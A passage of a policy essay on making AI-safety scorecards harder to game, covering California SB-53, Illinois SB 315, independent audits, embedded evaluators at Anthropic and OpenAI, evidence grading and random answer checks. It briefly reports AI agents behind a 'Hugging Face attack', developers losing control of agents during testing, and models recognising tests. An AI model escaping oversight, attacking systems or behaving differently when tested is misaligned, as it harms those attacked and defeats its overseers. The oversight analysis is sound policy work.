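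SB-53 lets employees who blow the whistle sue over retaliation, according to Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act*. But late amendments removed contractors from the protections, and *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports criticism that the law now covers too few people. Contractors may well know whether a test took place, so leaving them out lowers the chance that a false claim about testing will be exposed.

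A developer caught making false safety claims can lose much more than the fine, through lawsuits and damage to its reputation. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) alleges that OpenAI misled the public by saying it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight. The state wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices it objects to, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If the state wins, OpenAI could owe far more than $1 million. OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major developer has found, and no court has yet ruled on the allegations.

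The complaint's title page cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB-53. The newer law didn't cover the attack (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI had opposed SB-53 but asked California in August to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

If a company made the same false claim in its framework, a system card and a compliance statement, and a court counted these as three violations, the maximum fine would be $3 million. In Illinois, the limit rises from $1 million for the first violation to $3 million for each later one.

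The formula is too optimistic because it assumes that every exposed false statement leads to a fine. Under SB-53, only the Attorney General can seek the fine, and he has to sue and win. The law also exempts false statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. If the Attorney General wins fines in half of the cases that auditors expose, the necessary penalty in the first example doubles to $20 million.

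### What the laws make public

SB-53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. If they make a material change, they have 30 days to publish the new version and explain the change, according to PolicyRisk's *California SB 53*. They must also publish a report when they release a new model. These rules help raters because a missing document or an unexplained change may now violate the law as well as justify a lower score.

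The ban on false statements may be even more useful. It covers materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. For large developers, it also covers statements about whether they comply with their own frameworks. As summarised, the ban isn't limited to documents the law requires, so it could apply to answers in a scorecard's survey. A rater could therefore ask, "Did you carry out every test your framework requires for this model?" A false "yes" would be riskier for the company than a vague claim to take testing seriously.

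Much of the other information goes only to officials. SB-53 gives developers 15 days to report critical safety incidents, but the public gets only anonymised totals. Summaries of the risks from models that developers use internally are confidential. A rater could still compare the state's total with companies' survey answers. If the state received 12 reports and the companies admitted to four incidents between them, the rater would have a good reason to ask about the other eight. Differences in definitions or in which companies each source covers could explain some of the gap.

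New York's amended RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow the same template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Illinois sets shorter deadlines for reporting incidents, at 72 hours, or 24 if people are at imminent risk of death or serious injury. Its main addition is a requirement that developers with more than $500 million in revenue undergo an annual independent audit from January 2028. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from disclosure to verification.

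| Law or code | What companies publish | What they send to officials |
|---|---|---|
| California SB-53 | Frameworks, reasons for changes, reports on new models | Incident reports, summaries of risks from internal use |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frameworks, reports on new models, some audit information from 2028 | Incident reports, summaries of risks from internal use |
| EU code of practice | Summaries of frameworks and model reports, where necessary | Full frameworks, model reports, serious incidents |

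The EU code is voluntary, but the Commission can enforce the underlying AI Act by demanding documents and evaluating models itself. This could make the information that companies send to the Commission more accurate. But scorecard makers won't see most of that information, so they can't assume that a signatory's unpublished report is good.

Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026) describes Illinois's upcoming audits as compliance audits. These can establish whether a company did what its framework promised, but a framework full of "may" is easy to comply with, so raters would still have to judge the framework's promises.

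### How much an audit can establish

An audit can range from a week with a finished model to years inside a company. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Miles Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to show how much confidence an audit deserves. The lowest level is a time-limited audit of particular systems. The highest involves continuous checks designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor.

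An assurance level describes how strong the evidence about a company is, and strong evidence can show bad practice. Suppose one auditor spends two weeks with a model and finds no serious weakness, while another spends a year inside a different company and finds three. The second company may look worse only because its auditor could see more. A scorecard should publish the assurance level beside the findings instead of adding the two into a single score.

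Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover the whole organisation, because many risks depend on how a company uses and monitors a model. Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests models for deception, makes a similar case in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). It argues that tests of a finished model couldn't have prevented the Hugging Face attack, which happened much earlier in development. Such tests also don't show whether the company's monitoring works, and a model may recognise them as tests.

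### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to place independent evaluators inside his company with access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. On 29 September, Anthropic, OpenAI and other large American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord encourages them to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). It is voluntary, so a company that breaks it faces embarrassment but no fine. Raters should treat a signature as a promise and score separately whether audits take place.

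Anthropic acted first, announcing on 15 October that it had started giving access to a team from METR, which will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators.

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November:

- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, investigating whether models try to undermine their own safety controls or those of their successors.
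- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run based on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI also plans to have it assess a monitoring system.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research group, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception.
- Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally, will help OpenAI to monitor and debug training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some.

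OpenAI's evaluators will see much more than a rater who reads a system card. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that they can get training data, source code and unfinished versions of models. But Apollo's access covers only agreed claims, models and periods, and OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may talk to, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of Altman's pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees. That seems right, since employees don't normally need approval for each subject they look into.

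The publication terms are better than giving OpenAI a simple veto. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it can't ask for a finding to be removed just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls these "meta-transparency" rights. They address one of the main reasons companies can benefit from silence, which is that readers often don't know any evidence exists.

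By December 2026, the new arrangements had led to contracts and some access, but apparently no published findings. OpenAI's pilots could hardly have produced any yet, because Transluce's six-week pilot runs until at least late December and Apollo's four-month pilot until at least mid-March 2027.

METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) covers part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. For this review, METR saw five passages missing from the report's public version and received answers to more than two dozen questions. METR says it tried to indicate where private evidence had influenced its conclusions. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), companies gave METR their most capable internal models but also approved which private information it could publish. Readers therefore can't assume that the *Frontier Risk Report* contains everything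 important METR learned.

### Four objections to audits

Companies object to audits partly because an auditor could leak valuable or dangerous information. The risk is real. METR reports that attackers stole one of its access keys in 2026 and later probed its public systems, although it believes they got nothing sensitive. Companies can reduce the risk by having evaluators work on their premises or by letting them publish conclusions without the underlying secrets. But if the public can't see the evidence, it has to trust the auditor, which is a good reason to let auditors describe what they saw and what they had to leave out.

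Audits are also expensive. METR raised about $71 million in commitments over six months for audits and other research. That is a lot for a nonprofit, but the largest developers could afford it. Illinois exempts companies with less revenue. A few targeted checks would make more sense for smaller developers.

A harder problem is the shortage of qualified people. After Anthropic's announcement, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argued in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He pointed out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. Six people can still check a few specific claims, as Apollo proposes, but readers may take the result as approval of everything the team had no time to examine. METR is also working with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so its mistakes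 could affect what the public believes about two of the leading developers.

Financial ties also raise questions about evaluators' independence. Anthropic funds Accenture's work directly, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess, a rule that would exclude Accenture. Mowshowitz, citing The Information, says OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. If so, Goodfire's independence is also open to question, though it reportedly turned the offer down, which counts in its favour.

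A common fund could pay auditors and assign them at random, as in the Gujarat experiment. Illinois requires each developer to hire its own auditor. Anthropic is discussing a third option with nonprofits, which would audit the company using their own money. Anthropic would not pay these auditors, but it would still decide whether to invite them back. An auditor with guaranteed access for several years would have less reason to be lenient.

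Auditors also depend on employees who feel free to talk. In October, OpenAI dismissed three people, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were actually dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Outsiders can't determine who is right, but current employees who read about the dismissals might reasonably become more cautious.

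### Asking for counts and contracts

Raters can make their scorecards harder to game without waiting for any of these audits. For its indicator on outside testing before release, the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey asked companies whether they had commissioned tests, and from whom. In *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI lists several organisations and says they had access to early and final versions of its model o3. But TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reports that METR, one of the testers, had expressed concern about how little time it got. Both statements can be true, so a rater who recorded only a "yes" would miss the problem.

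The institute has since started to ask about access, duration and payment. A stricter version could ask for:

- the number of person-days each outside group spent on the model
- the dates when testing began and ended, when employees started to use the model widely, and when the public got it
- the number of serious weaknesses the testers reported, and how many the company fixed before release
- the contract clauses on payment, publication and the company's right to remove findings

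Precise answers are easier to disprove because the testers have their own records of the contracts and dates. A legal investigation can also obtain counts that a survey can't. According to California's complaint, OpenAI admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

The drawbacks of these questions are that they take longer to answer, some contracts are confidential, and companies may decide not to take part at all. Counts can also create new ways to game the score. If the rater gives credit for person-days, a company can pay for a hundred days of superficial testing. If the rater gives credit for having few weaknesses, the company can hire testers who won't find many. It is safer for raters to use the counts as evidence for a judgement than to award points for them directly.

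### Grading the evidence

The rater could next give an answer more credit when the evidence for it is stronger. The percentages below are only an example.

| Evidence for the testing | Share of the available points |
|---|---|
| The company's own statement | 25% |
| The tester confirms the dates and its access | 50% |
| The tester publishes a report that the company couldn't veto | 75% |
| Someone independent checks the contract and test records | 100% |

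If good testing is worth ten points, a company that only claims to have done it would get 2.5. This reduces the reward for a well-written false answer, but also the score of an honest company whose testers can't publish, perhaps because their work involves weapons. Small developers would find the higher grades harder to afford. The rater should therefore show the quality of the testing and of the evidence separately, so readers can tell weak testing from poorly documented testing.

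### Separating "unknown" from "absent"

Z.ai admitted it had commissioned no outside testing, while DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral did not say whether they had. A scorecard could mark outside testing as "absent" for Z.ai and "unknown" for the other three. It could then give Z.ai one point out of ten for answering and show the others' scores as a range from zero to ten.

The rater could rank companies by the lower end of the range so that they don't benefit from its width. Z.ai would then come slightly ahead. The credit for honesty has to be small, or a company could score higher by admitting it ran no tests than by running mediocre ones.

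Score ranges make a scorecard less convenient. If three of ten equally weighted indicators are unknown and a company has earned 50 of the 70 possible points on the rest, its total is between 50 and 80. That range may overlap with those of most competitors, which makes the result hard to sum up in a headline. But the uncertainty exists whether or not the rater publishes it, and reporting a range requires no new evidence.

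### Checking a random sample

Random checks are much better at catching a company that gives many false answers than one that gives a single false answer. Suppose the rater picks five of a company's 35 answers at random and asks for proof. If the checkers always recognise a false answer, a company with one false answer has a 14% chance of being caught, while a company with seven has a 70% chance.

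Raters can deter false answers with point deductions as well as financial penalties. If checkers select one in seven answers and recognise only half of the false ones they select, each false answer has a one in 14 chance of being caught. The deduction must then exceed 14 points to deter a false answer that gains one point. Such a large deduction would make the total a poor guide to the company's other practices, so the rater could also publish the score without the penalty.

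Five checks for each of nine companies add up to 45 per edition, which somebody has to pay for. The checks also require the companies' consent, because a nonprofit can't force them to open their records. If a company refuses, the rater can label its answers "unverified" and give them only the lowest share of points. The rater should let companies respond before it accuses them of lying, which takes time and may require a lawyer.

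### Changing some of the questions

If a scorecard uses the same indicators every time, companies will learn which answers earn points. It could instead keep 25 indicators in every edition and draw another ten from a published list of 30, so that companies wouldn't know in advance which ten would count.

This doesn't automatically favour honest companies. Each indicator on the list counts only one time in three, so companies have less reason to fake it but also less reason to improve it. The method works when real practice improves many indicators at once and a company has to fake each one separately. For example, questions about outside testing might cover the testers' access in one edition and what the company did with their findings in the next. A company that had done the testing could answer both from its records.

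The main drawback is that scores are no longer comparable over time. A company's score might rise because it improved or because the indicators drawn happened to suit it. Stanford's transparency index had the same comparability problem in 2025. A rater can limit the damage by publishing a separate score for the 25 permanent indicators and using only that score to describe trends. This gives companies a reason to focus their gaming on the permanent indicators, so those should be the hardest to fake.

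### Publishing the spread of grades

An average grade of C for outside testing can hide that one reviewer gave an A and another an F. The rater can show such disagreement by publishing the individual grades without reviewers' names, along with the number of reviewers for each domain.

Reviewers may object that a company could still guess who gave the F, especially on a panel of seven, so some might grade more cautiously. Publishing only the highest and lowest grades would protect them a little more. Journalists may also quote whichever grade makes the better story. But the Future of Life Institute already has these grades, so publishing the spread would take almost no extra work.
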